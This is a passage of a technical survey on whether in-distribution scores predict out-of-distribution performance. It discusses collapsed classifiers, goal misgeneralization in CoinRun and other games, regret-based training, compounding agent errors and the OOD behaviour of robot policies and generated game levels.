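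A model with higher ID accuracy can do worse OOD when the mix of cases changes. Suppose it is five points more accurate than the model it replaces on most OOD cases, but two points less accurate on one group. If that group makes up 30% of the cases, overall accuracy rises by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 2 = 2.9 points. The gain disappears when the group reaches 5/7 of the cases, about 71%. A clinic that specializes in the affected condition could well exceed that share, so the new model could be less accurate there even if it is more accurate in a general hospital. Patients in the group are worse off at any share, which is the main concern of Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues. They add that a biased association, such as one between occupation and gender, can be present in both the training and test data, so that average accuracy makes it look harmless.

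### A line made by broken models

Sometimes an apparent line comes from the models themselves. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on census data from California to predict whether a working adult earns more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on other states and Puerto Rico. In one version, the classifiers learned from the original table. In another, they learned from embeddings. To make these, the researchers turned each row into a sentence and had a language model convert it into a list of numbers.

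Many classifiers in the second version collapsed, meaning that they gave the same answer for everyone. Such a classifier's accuracy is the share of people for whom that answer is right, so all classifiers that collapse to the same answer fall on the same point in a plot of OOD against ID accuracy. In one combination of classifier type and embedding, with California as the ID test and Puerto Rico as the OOD test, about 62% of the classifiers had collapsed on both. R² was much higher than for the same classifiers trained on the original table, although those that had not collapsed showed no linear trend.

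Ten invented models show how this happens. Six have collapsed, with 60% ID and 90% OOD accuracy. The other four have ID accuracies of 78%, 80%, 80% and 82%, and OOD accuracies of 74%, 78%, 70% and 74%. R² is zero for these four but 0.94 for all ten, because any two separate clusters lie close to a straight line. The line slopes downward, which R² doesn't show.

The collapsed classifiers were also among the most accurate in Puerto Rico, where most people in the data earned less than $50,000. Mattioli and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the macro F1 score, which weights both income groups equally. The collapsed models scored poorly on this measure, but a misleading correlation remained. A more direct safeguard is to count how often each model gives each answer and remove the models that always give the same one before fitting the line.

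## What unseen levels cannot reveal about a reinforcement learning agent

Like the tumor classifiers, two agents with the same score on held-out levels can differ in ways the score doesn't show. They may pursue different aims or react differently to a mistake. Some limits of held-out scores follow from the definitions alone, while researchers know of others only from experiments.

### Policies that score the same on every held-out level

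Suppose that the policies π<sub>1</sub> and π<sub>2</sub> behave identically in every state that π<sub>1</sub> can reach on levels from the training generator, whose context distribution is *p*(*c*). In all other states they may differ. On any level from this generator, both policies start in the same way and choose each action with the same probability, so they also reach each next state with the same probability. Repeating this step until the episode ends gives

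R(π<sub>1</sub>, *M*<sub>c</sub>) = R(π<sub>2</sub>, *M*<sub>c</sub>) for every *c* with *p*(*c*) > 0

The two policies therefore have the same expected in-distribution (ID) return, and testing on more held-out levels cannot distinguish them. If the agent is later used on levels from another distribution *q*(*c*), the policies' returns can differ only on levels that the training generator never produces. When every episode scores 0 or 1, their expected out-of-distribution (OOD) returns can differ by as much as the share of such levels in *q*. If that share is 30%, one policy's expected return could be 0.3 higher than the other's.

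In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right end of the level. A reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the right end would be given at the same moment in every level, so the agent's training data would be identical under either reward. Training therefore can't distinguish the two aims any more than testing on unseen levels can. Which aim the agent's behavior serves depends on the inductive biases of the network and the training algorithm, meaning their tendency to find some solutions more readily than others. We can't deduce which aim that will be, but we can test it by moving the coin away from the right end.

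### The moved coin

For *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels for 200 million timesteps, then tested them on new levels with the coin at a random but reachable position. The agents still avoided obstacles and ran to the right end, but they generally ignored the coin, though they sometimes ran into it by accident. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills under the shift but pursues an aim other than the one that earned reward in training.

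Koch and colleagues found the same kind of failure in other games adapted from Procgen:

| Game | Training levels | Test levels | Behavior on test levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese at a random position | Goes to the corner |
| Maze with a gem | One yellow gem at a random position | A yellow star and a red gem | Goes to the yellow star |
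| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collects every key before opening the last chest |

In Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Collecting every key is a good strategy while keys are scarce, but it wastes time once they are plentiful. An agent can therefore learn a different goal from the intended one even if the two don't match perfectly in training.

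Standard CoinRun levels cannot distinguish between the aims of moving right, reaching the end wall and touching the coin. In a further experiment, Koch and colleagues examined the agent's policy and its critic, a network that estimates future reward from the current state. The training algorithm, PPO, trains the two together. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Koch and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right through it every time, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The policy's behavior fits the aim of moving right, and the critic's estimates fit the aim of reaching the wall, although the actual reward was for touching the coin.

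Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, a network with memory and ten training seeds. They set aside almost 100 million level seeds for training and kept the version from each run that earned the most reward in periodic evaluations. Agents trained with the coin at the end of the level still typically ran past it when it was in the middle. As expected from the argument above, neither the large number of levels nor the selection of the best-scoring version prevented the failure.

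They also tested the agents with an invisible coin. The average reward over 1,000 episodes was nearly the same as with a visible one, which suggests that the agents had been collecting the moved coins mostly by chance. By contrast, agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level collected coins placed anywhere in it.

### Why 59% is not a rate of pursuing the coin

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent on *CoinRun* in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin on 59.13% of them. A policy that switched at random between moving right, up and right, and down and right collected it on 55.50%, so the agent's score doesn't show that it pursued the coin a little more than half the time. Many coins lie close to the route to the right end, so a policy that gets far enough will touch many of them.

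The remaining 3.63 points don't measure how often the agent pursues the coin either. If both policies played 50,000 levels, the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 points, so chance doesn't explain the lead. The trained agent also avoids monsters and lava, which lets it travel further and pass more coins. Armstrong and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation for the lead, and show the agent jumping against the right wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

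The success rate depends on both an agent's goal and its skill. An agent that heads for every coin but dies on the way in 41% of levels gets the same score as one that never heads for the coin, never dies, and touches it by accident in 59%. Researchers can tell the two apart by making the coin invisible, as Shah and colleagues did, or by counting separately how often the agent dies or gets stuck and how often it reaches the end without the coin, as Koch and colleagues did. Differences in skill can also produce a correlation between ID and OOD scores across a group of agents, even if none of them pursues the coin, because better survival skills raise the score on both standard and moved-coin levels.

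Armstrong and colleagues addressed the failure with ACE, a proprietary algorithm that uses unlabeled experience from the new levels. Their agent explored 50 of these levels without receiving any reward. ACE compared the images it collected with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right end and one for touching the coin. After a person chose the second, the agent trained on the new levels for 100,000 timesteps, using that function in place of actual rewards. It then collected the coin on 71.70% of test levels. An agent trained on the average of both functions, without a human choice, did so on 65.42%. The method reduced the failure in this game, but it requires access to levels from the new distribution, which a developer with only an in-distribution score doesn't have.

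### When revealing levels are rare

The simplest remedy is to add training levels on which the two aims lead to different behavior. Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin at a random position in 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of levels, and the failure became less common as the share grew. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) describe 2% as enough to prevent the failure in that experiment, but prove that a small share may not be enough in general.

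Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and call a level revealing if a policy can be optimal for the wrong aim and still fall more than *C* short of the best possible true return. Revealing levels make up a share α of the training distribution and a larger share β of the deployment distribution. On all other levels, any policy that is optimal for the wrong aim is also optimal for the right one. A policy that is optimal for the wrong aim on every level loses nothing on these other levels and at most 1 on each revealing level, so its average loss on the training distribution is at most α. If training stops within ε of the best possible return and α ≤ ε, it can end with this policy, which can lose more than β*C* in deployment. With α = 0.01, β = 1 and *C* = 0.5, an agent could be within 0.01 of the best possible ID return and more than 0.5 below the best possible OOD return.

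In this case, some held-out levels from the same distribution are revealing, but a tester may not draw any of them. The tester needs about 300 levels for a 95% chance of drawing at least one when α is 1%, and about 300,000 when α is 0.001%. Even then, one failure hardly affects the average, so the tester would have to recognize the unusual level and look at its result separately.

The theorem shows only that the failure is possible. To find out when it happens, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small grid worlds and varied α, the share of training levels that were revealing, from 0.001% to 10%. Under ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed distribution, agents in two of the worlds misgeneralized until α reached about 10%. In the third, where a mouse had to find cheese that usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough. The share needed to prevent misgeneralization depends on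 the task, so the 2% from CoinRun is not a general rule.

Their proposed remedy replaces average return with regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible return on a level:

G(π, *c*) = max<sub>π′</sub> R(π′, *M*<sub>c</sub>) − R(π, *M*<sub>c</sub>)

A second algorithm, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores the cheese, its regret is high on levels where the cheese is away from the dish, so these levels become more common in training. The ideal result is a policy with the lowest possible worst-case regret. In the basic version of the theory, the policy has full information about the level, so it could be optimal on every level and have a worst-case regret of zero. A policy within ε of this ideal has regret of at most ε on any level, and therefore on any mixture of levels.

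This guarantee covers a shift to any distribution over the levels available to the adversary, but real adversaries are imperfect. In the experiments, they usually made revealing levels more common and prevented the failure at some shares of revealing levels where ordinary training did not. The best combination used an adversary that could edit levels and an algorithm that calculated the exact best return, and it worked at every nonzero share tested. When regret was estimated from the agent's own past results, the same adversary did worse than ordinary training in the world with keys and chests, because high returns were so rare on the revealing levels that the estimates of the best possible return were too low. When training contained no revealing levels, the method worked only if the edits could create them. The method also requires a correct reward on those levels.

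### Forecasting an agent's choices from its training

An agent's training history might reveal its aim even if its ID score doesn't. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given shape and color in small mazes. Twelve agents trained on one object, and the other 96 on one object and then another. The training mazes contained only the goal object, so an agent could earn full reward by going to anything that wasn't a wall. Each test maze contained one of 276 pairs of objects, and Brown and Young recorded which object each agent reached first.

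The agents' choices were mostly predictable. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, and fitted these scores to three quarters of the pairs. For 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually influenced the choices more than color, whereas Koch and colleagues' gem-seeking agent had followed color. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. Two agents that finish training on the same task can therefore make different choices when the task changes.

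Brown and Young then built a model that predicts these choices from the sequence of training goals. It represents an agent by ten numbers, one for each color or shape, and simulates how training changes them. The model used the same 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents in an enlarged dataset. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the choices of agents with two stages better than the simpler alternatives they tried. A developer could use these predictions to change the training before deployment, though Brown and Young did not test this. They used only one type of network and one training seed per agent, and with one seed it is unclear how much the preferences would vary between repeated runs.

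### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Because an agent's actions determine which states it reaches, a mistake may put it in a situation that was rare in training. In the simplest case, an agent has the same probability *e* of a fatal error at every step, regardless of what happened before. Its probability of surviving *T* steps is

P(success) = (1 − *e*)<sup>*T*</sup> ≈ exp(−*eT*)

Over 200 steps, an agent with an error rate of 0.1% per step succeeds about 82% of the time, and one with an error rate of 1% succeeds about 13% of the time. A fall in accuracy from 99.9% to 99% would hardly matter for most classifiers, but it makes a fairly reliable agent usually fail.

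The ID score can predict OOD performance well even when episodes are long. By the formula, the logarithm of the success rate is roughly −*eT*. If a shift multiplies every agent's error rate by the same factor, the agents keep their ranking, and a plot of their log OOD success rates against their log ID success rates is close to a straight line. The ranking can change if the factor differs between agents. Suppose two agents have ID error rates of 0.01% and 0.02%, and succeed in 98.0% and 96.1% of episodes. If the shift raises the first agent's error rate a hundredfold and the second's tenfold, their success rates fall to 13% and 67%.

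Most mistakes don't end an episode immediately, so success also depends on the ability to recover, which ordinary levels rarely test. Suppose two agents each make a mistake in 0.01% of steps, in episodes of about 200 steps. One recovers from 90% of its mistakes and the other from 10%, and any mistake without recovery ends the episode in failure. They would succeed on 99.8% and 98.2% of held-out levels, a gap smaller than the 2.2-point standard deviation between training runs in one of the CoinRun experiments. If a distribution shift caused both agents to make mistakes in 1% of steps, their success rates would fall to 82% and 16%.

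These examples are calculations that assume independent errors, but the errors of real agents are seldom independent. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, by Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), gives a worst-case bound, without that assumption, on how much return an agent can lose by deviating from a good policy. The bound grows with 1/(1 − *g*)², as in the simulation lemma, where *g* is the discount factor. For rewards of at most 1 and *g* = 0.99, a policy whose action probabilities differ from the good policy's by an average of 0.1% can lose up to 20 of a possible 100 points of value.

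An agent can also reach unfamiliar states by doing well. In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. Each shield destroys one monster. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so shields are valuable then. When agents trained on 25-step episodes played for 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting useless shields. They gathered fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes, while agents trained on 100-step episodes did about as well as the 200-step agents. Testing on new layouts for 25 steps would not have exposed the problem, because it appears only after the monsters are gone.

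In another of their experiments, an agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. As the agent improved, it cut down nearly all of them, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. The agent's own progress caused this distribution shift, without any change in the rules, so its earlier rise in reward was a misleading guide to its later performance.

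### Too few levels to identify the environment

When an agent trains on few levels, many different environments are consistent with its experience. Ghosh and colleagues treat this uncertainty as part of the task. From a prior over environments and the training data *D*, they form a posterior distribution P(*M* | *D*), which gives the probability of each possible environment *M* (a whole collection of levels). They then define an epistemic partially observable Markov decision process, in which each episode starts with a draw of *M* from this posterior and the agent gets no information about which one it was. If the prior is right, the expected test return of a policy π is its average over the posterior:

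E<sub>M∼P(M|D)</sub> [ R(π, *M*) ]

A policy that maximizes return on the training levels may do poorly by this measure. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so ordinary training teaches it to use the map. In a new zoo, reading the map is the worse strategy if the robot misreads more than 5% of new maps. The map contains all the necessary information, but the robot's training was too limited for it to read new maps reliably.

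They also built a version of image classification in which an agent guesses an image's label until it is right, losing a point for each wrong guess, with a limit of 20 guesses. On training images, the best policy is to give the known label immediately. An agent trained by a standard method learned to do this, but on new images it repeated its first guess even after that guess had proved wrong. An agent that instead rules out each wrong label and tries the next most likely one would also score perfectly on the training images. If the first guess is right on 90% of new images, the agent that repeats itself loses an average of 2 points per image, while the one that rules out labels loses between 0.1 and 0.9, depending on how soon it reaches the right label.

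Some randomness can help an agent that has no memory of its earlier guesses. Suppose one label is 90% likely to be correct and another 10%. Ghosh and colleagues show that, with no limit on guesses, such an agent should choose labels in proportion to the square roots of their probabilities. It would then choose these two labels 75% and 25% of the time and make 0.6 wrong guesses on average. If it always chose the likelier label, it would be stuck forever on 10% of images. This may help explain why Keshari's agents in Miner did better when they sampled actions.

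When an agent doesn't know which environment it is in, its best choice can be an action that is not the best in any of the possible environments. Suppose there are two equally likely environments and three actions. Action A earns 1 in the first environment and −2 in the second, action B earns −2 in the first and 1 in the second, and waiting earns 0 in both. An agent that knew its environment would choose A in the first and B in the second, but an agent that doesn't know would lose 0.5 on average with either action, so it does best by waiting.

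Ghosh and colleagues approximated the posterior by training four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels, with a penalty for disagreeing with a combined policy. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescales these values to add up to 1. They chose four Procgen games in which earlier studies had found large gaps between training and test performance, and compared this method, LEEP, with PPO using 200 training levels and five training seeds. LEEP had a higher test return than PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about the same return in BigFish. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's test return fell during training and ended below that of its initial random policy, while LEEP avoided this decline.

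In these experiments, the problem showed up on new levels from the training generator, so it mainly limits what a score on the training levels can predict. But an agent can still score well on held-out levels with a strategy that works only while new levels resemble the old ones. For example, the zoo robot might learn to read 97% of new maps drawn in the familiar style, which would make map reading better than looking through windows on the ID test. If zoos elsewhere use a different style and the robot can read only 60% of their maps, looking through windows is far better there. The Procgen comparison doesn't test whether LEEP's lead survives such a shift.

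### Fitting a line to returns

Accuracy always lies between 0 and 1, and chance performance is easy to calculate, but return has no such fixed scale. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that Koch and Langosco's group formally defined goal-directed behavior in their account of goal misgeneralization but didn't define what counts as low reward. The scale can also change with the distribution. An agent that collects apples at a steady rate earns eight times as much in 200 steps as in 25, so a higher return OOD than ID would not show that it is robust. Shah and colleagues could recognize the failure in Monster Gridworld because they compared the agent with others trained on longer episodes.

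Rescaling all returns on a test linearly, as Procgen's normalized return does within one game, leaves R² and the ranking unchanged. The probit transform used for classifiers requires values between 0 and 1, so researchers can apply it directly to the share of CoinRun levels an agent solves but not to an unbounded score. Even for success rates, it may be the wrong choice. Suppose 20% of the test levels are impossible, and every agent solves the same share of the remaining levels as it does of held-out ones. Its OOD success rate is then exactly 0.8 times its ID success rate, which is a straight line. The probit transform turns this line into a curve that flattens near 0.84, the probit value of 80%. With independent fatal errors and a common increase in error rates, the logarithm of the success rate gives a straight line instead. The good probit fits for image classifiers are therefore no reason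 to expect the same scale to suit agents.

Limits on the possible return can also hide a relation between ID and OOD performance. If nearly all agents solve every held-out level, their ID scores are too similar to explain differences in OOD performance. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' grid worlds, the highest possible OOD score was lower because some test levels had no solution. They used the score of agents trained only on revealing levels as a guide to the highest score to expect. Regret handles unsolvable levels better because they add nothing to it, but computing it requires the best possible return on each level.

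Agents that score near the minimum on both tests can produce a misleadingly high R², as the collapsed classifiers did with the census data. But an agent can also score below a random policy. Shah and colleagues tested an agent that had learned to follow an expert partner through a series of colored spheres. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and scored far below a random policy, even though it could observe its negative rewards. Cutting off scores at the random policy's level would hide the most harmful failures.

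Chance differences between training runs can hide a relation between methods too. If these differences are independent on the two tests, the expected correlation is roughly

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(*r*<sub>ID</sub> · *r*<sub>OOD</sub>)

where each *r* is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences between methods. Suppose the methods' true average scores have a standard deviation of 2 points on both tests and correlate perfectly, while single runs of one method vary with a standard deviation of 2 points ID and 6 points OOD. With one run per method, *r* is 0.5 for the ID scores and 0.1 for the OOD scores, so the observed correlation is only about 0.22. With ten runs per method, it rises to about 0.69.

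Usually, though, researchers run both tests on the same trained agents, so the chance differences in the two scores are not independent. A lucky training run may produce an agent that does better on both. With one run per method, several equally good methods could therefore appear to show that ID gains carry over to OOD performance. The relation would be real for those agents and useful for choosing among them, but it would not help a researcher choose a method for the next training run. Comparing only a few methods adds another risk, because two unrelated rankings of four methods match exactly about 4% of the time.

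## Control and game experiments that measured both scores

### Six control tasks with adjustable physics

Few reinforcement learning studies report both an ID and an OOD score for the same methods. An early one is by Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used six simulated control tasks, including CartPole, where a cart must keep a pole upright, and Hopper, where a one-legged robot must travel 20 meters. The experimenter can change the physics of these tasks, such as the length of the pole or the power of the robot's motors. Each task has three versions:

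- Deterministic (D): every physical setting has its default value.
- Random (R): each episode draws every setting from a range around its default.
- Extreme (E): each episode draws every setting from two intervals, one just below the range in R and one just above it.

A pendulum's length, for example, is 1 in D, between 0.75 and 1.25 in R, and either 0.5 to 0.75 or 1.25 to 1.5 in E. An agent's score is the percentage of 1,000 test episodes in which it reaches the task's goal. If DR is the success rate of agents trained on D and tested on R, and so on, the two main scores are

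Interpolation = RR

Extrapolation = (DR × DE × RE)<sup>1/3</sup>

Interpolation is an ordinary ID score, and Extrapolation is the geometric mean of three OOD scores.

Packer and colleagues tested two standard algorithms, A2C and PPO, and combined each with two methods meant to improve generalization. EPOpt trains mainly on the 10% of episodes with the lowest reward. RL² feeds past actions and rewards into a network with memory so the agent can adapt to the physics of its environment. They ran some methods with both a feedforward network (FF) and a recurrent one (RC), which has memory. The table shows success rates averaged over the six tasks, with standard deviations over five runs.

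| Algorithm and network | Interpolation (%) | Extrapolation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EPOpt-PPO, FF | 85.15 ± 6.59 | 59.26 ± 5.81 |
| A2C, FF | 76.63 ± 1.48 | 63.72 ± 2.08 |
| A2C, RC | 72.22 ± 2.95 | 60.76 ± 2.80 |
| PPO, FF | 70.57 ± 6.67 | 48.37 ± 3.21 |
| RL²-A2C, RC | 46.32 ± 4.71 | 33.54 ± 4.64 |
| PPO, RC | 41.03 ± 6.59 | 21.59 ± 10.08 |
| RL²-PPO, RC | 29.93 ± 8.97 | 21.36 ± 4.41 |
| EPOpt-A2C, RC | 20.89 ± 1.39 | 5.42 ± 0.24 |
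| EPOpt-PPO, RC | 15.40 ± 3.86 | 9.99 ± 7.39 |
| EPOpt-A2C, FF | 7.68 ± 0.61 | 2.35 ± 1.59 |

Interpolation and Extrapolation scores have a rank correlation of 0.95 and an R² of 0.96, close to the values for image classifiers. But several of these methods hardly learned the tasks and aren't realistic choices. Among the four methods with the highest Interpolation scores, the rank correlation is only 0.4. With feedforward networks, EPOpt-PPO scores 8.5 points higher than A2C on Interpolation but 4.5 points lower on Extrapolation.

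Chance could explain part of this reversal. With five runs per method, EPOpt-PPO's lead on Interpolation is about 2.8 standard errors, while A2C's lead on Extrapolation is about 1.6.

### Where the reversal comes from

The results for each task show something that the averages hide:

| Task | A2C, Interpolation | EPOpt-PPO, Interpolation | A2C, Extrapolation | EPOpt-PPO, Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
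| Acrobot | 72.9 | 69.2 | 66.6 | 65.1 |
| CartPole | 100.0 | 99.5 | 93.6 | 73.6 |
| MountainCar | 84.1 | 84.9 | 89.7 | 87.4 |
| Pendulum | 99.9 | 77.3 | 90.3 | 54.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 92.0 | 99.3 | 40.5 | 53.4 |
| Hopper | 11.0 | 80.8 | 1.6 | 21.4 |

The same method leads on both scores in five of the six tasks, and in the sixth, MountainCar, the differences are small. The reversal in the averages comes from changes in the size of the leads. In Hopper, EPOpt-PPO's lead shrinks from 70 points on the ID test to 20 under the shift because both methods do badly there. In CartPole, both methods score near 100% on the ID test, so A2C leads by only half a point, but its lead grows to 20 points under the shift. A developer working on one of these tasks would usually have picked the better method from the ID scores, but someone looking for the best all-round method could have been misled by the average.

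ID scores are less helpful for choosing among all ten combinations. In Acrobot, HalfCheetah and Hopper, the combination with the highest Interpolation score also has the highest Extrapolation score. In CartPole, three combinations tie at 100% on Interpolation but range from 83% to 94% on Extrapolation. In Pendulum, A2C with a recurrent network scores 0.1 points higher than A2C with a feedforward network on Interpolation, but almost 11 points lower on Extrapolation. HalfCheetah has a clear winner, but four of the other combinations range from 62% to 95% on Interpolation and only from 38% to 43% on Extrapolation.

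The size of an ID gain is a poor predictor of the size of the OOD gain. Adding EPOpt to PPO with a feedforward network raised Interpolation by 4 points and Extrapolation by 15 in HalfCheetah. In Hopper, it raised Interpolation by 41 points and Extrapolation by 11.

Another difficulty is that Extrapolation mostly measures different agents from Interpolation. Only RE comes from agents trained on varied physics, while DR and DE come from agents trained on fixed physics. If DR, DE and RE were 80%, 40% and 60%, the Extrapolation score, which is their geometric mean, would be 57.7%. If DE then fell to 5%, the score would fall to 28.8%, even though the agents trained on R had not changed. In Pendulum, PPO with a feedforward network scored 0% when trained and tested on fixed physics, 31.8% on Interpolation and 0% on Extrapolation. The failure of the fixed-physics agents would be enough to explain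 the 0% on Extrapolation, because a geometric mean is zero if any of its parts is zero. Comparing RR with RE would show how the same agents did on both tests, but the main table and the supplement give only the combined Extrapolation score.

OOD conditions also aren't always harder. In MountainCar, where a car has to climb a hill, A2C and feedforward PPO did better on Extrapolation than on Interpolation. Packer and colleagues suggest that the extreme version is mostly easy, because in much of it a strong push gets the car up the hill quickly. Their plots of reward against the physical settings support this explanation.

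### A robot finger and unfamiliar colors

Agents in these control tasks receive exact measurements of position and speed. An agent that works from camera images has to extract this information first, and a distribution shift can disrupt that step even if the agent would otherwise choose the right actions. In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) trained the part that processes images separately from the part that chooses actions. Their agents control a robot finger with three joints, which has to reach a cube or push it to a target position.

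They first trained 240 encoders, networks that compress a camera image into ten numbers, on simulated images of cubes in eight colors. They then kept the encoders fixed and trained 11,520 policies that take these numbers and measurements such as the joint angles as input. The policies trained on only four of the eight colors, and half of them trained with a penalty on the size of the first-layer weights.

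The other four colors are new to the policy but familiar to the encoder, and further colors are new to both. On both tasks, policies with higher ID reward tended to earn more reward on the four colors the encoder had seen. On colors new to both the policy and the encoder, ID reward did not correlate with OOD reward. The narrow range of ID scores on the reaching task can't fully explain this lack of correlation. Nearly all the reaching policies had almost perfect ID scores, but the small differences between them still correlated with reward on the colors familiar to the encoder.

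A more likely explanation is that the policy gets its information about the cube only through the encoder. If the encoder has learned to locate cubes of a color that is new to the policy, the policy still receives a usable position, and only the color value is unfamiliar. If the color is also new to the encoder, the position may be wrong too. Suppose two encoders locate cubes of familiar colors to within 1 cm, but one is off by 10 cm when the cube is an unfamiliar green. Policies trained with them could earn the same ID reward, even on held-out episodes with familiar colors, yet one would send the finger to the wrong place when the cube is green.

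### A cheap test of the encoder

Träuble and colleagues therefore tested the encoders directly. They trained a small network on images with familiar colors to predict the joint angles and the cube's position and rotation from the ten numbers an encoder outputs, then measured its error on images with unfamiliar colors. Training a reaching policy takes about 1,000 times as much computation as training this small network, and training a pushing policy takes about ten times as much as training a reaching policy.

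For the reaching task, Träuble and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.80 between this encoder score and the policies' reward on colors new to both the encoder and the policies. One correlation is for policies trained with the weight penalty and the other is for policies trained without it. When they measured the small network's accuracy on familiar colors instead, the correlations were −0.11 and −0.17. The score that predicted OOD reward was therefore itself an OOD score, measured on the encoder under the same shift. Computing it requires some labeled images from the new distribution but no further policy training.

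The encoder doesn't always fail on unfamiliar inputs. When Träuble and colleagues replaced the cube with a sphere, a shape absent from the encoders' training, all the tested policies still came within 5 cm of it on average if they had trained on its color. When the color was also new to the encoder, almost 70% of them did. The policy's success depends on whether the encoder still outputs a usable position, and the encoder's training data is only a rough guide to that.

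Training an encoder on more varied images doesn't guarantee good OOD performance either. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared encoders pretrained on other image data with encoders trained from scratch along with the agent. Only one pretrained encoder, VC-1, did well under distribution shift in both groups of tasks. In one group, the pretrained encoders did worse than those trained from scratch.

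The weight penalty generally improved the policies' performance on both kinds of unfamiliar color, but it lowered their ID reward, slightly for reaching and substantially for pushing. A developer who chose the setting with the higher ID reward would therefore have rejected the penalty.

### What held on the real robot

Träuble and colleagues also tested 960 of the simulator-trained reaching policies on the physical robot with a red cube, without further training. Red was a training color, but the encoders had been trained on simulated images, so the real camera images were a large shift. Policies tended to do better on the robot if they had done well on unfamiliar colors in simulation, or if their encoders had scored high on the small network's test, especially when that test used real images. Encoders trained on images with added noise also transferred better. The encoder's error in reconstructing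 simulated images can be measured without labels, but it predicts performance on the robot less well.

They then selected 50 policies whose encoders scored well on real images and tested them with green and blue cubes. About 80% of these policies brought the finger within 5 cm of the cube. The researchers did not run the same test on policies with low-scoring encoders, so the result doesn't show how much the selection helped. The evidence for pushing is weaker still, consisting of example episodes in which selected policies moved the cube to its target. All these results come from one type of robot and one learning algorithm.

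### Generated levels and levels made by people

A natural OOD test in games is to train agents on generated levels and test them on human-designed ones. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) did this for four games in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*. They wrote a level generator for each game, with a difficulty setting from 0 to 1. They compared training only on levels of difficulty 1 with training that started at difficulty 0, then raised it by 0.01 after each win and lowered it by 0.01 after each loss. The table compares scores on generated levels of difficulty 1 with average scores across five human-designed levels.

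| Game | Difficulty in training | Score on generated levels | Score on human-designed levels | Random policy on human-designed levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelda | Fixed | 4.38 | 1.39 | 0.09 |
| Zelda | Adaptive | 4.51 | 2.41 | 0.09 |
| Solarfox | Fixed | 32.43 | 28.39 | −2.51 |
| Solarfox | Adaptive | 21.40 | 17.30 | −2.51 |
| Frogs | Fixed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Frogs | Adaptive | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
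| Boulderdash | Fixed | 8.32 | 6.97 | 2.05 |
| Boulderdash | Adaptive | 4.86 | 1.77 | 2.05 |

The ID score poorly predicts the level of the OOD score. In Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers, the agents with adaptive difficulty won 57% of generated levels and none of the human-designed ones. In Solarfox, where the player collects gems, the agent with fixed difficulty kept most of its score on the human-designed levels, although this result comes from a single training run. In the three games where both methods scored above zero on generated levels, the method that did better on those levels also did better on the human-designed ones, but if the rankings were unrelated, they would still match in all three games one time in eight.

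In Zelda, the agents trained with fixed difficulty improved from 3.56 to 4.38 on generated levels between 60 and 100 million training steps, while their average on the human-designed levels fell from 1.50 to 1.39. They were still learning about the generated levels, but this no longer helped them on the human-designed ones.

The generated test levels aren't equally in-distribution for both methods. In Solarfox and Boulderdash, adaptive training never reached difficulty 1 (in Boulderdash it stopped at about 0.2), so even the generated levels in the table are OOD for the agents trained that way.

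Justesen and colleagues also compared the human-designed levels with 1,000 generated ones by reducing each layout to two coordinates and looking for clusters. In Boulderdash, all five human-designed levels were far from the generated levels, but the agents with fixed difficulty lost only a little of their score. In Frogs, one human-designed level was a clear outlier because it has a river on the starting row, which the generator never produces. The other four were near a small cluster of generated levels, and Justesen and colleagues could not fully explain why the agents failed on them too. A general measure of how different two sets of levels look therefore didn't predict the loss of performance, much as distance bounds are of little use for predicting which classifiers will cope with a shift.

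### Curricula tested on hand-built mazes

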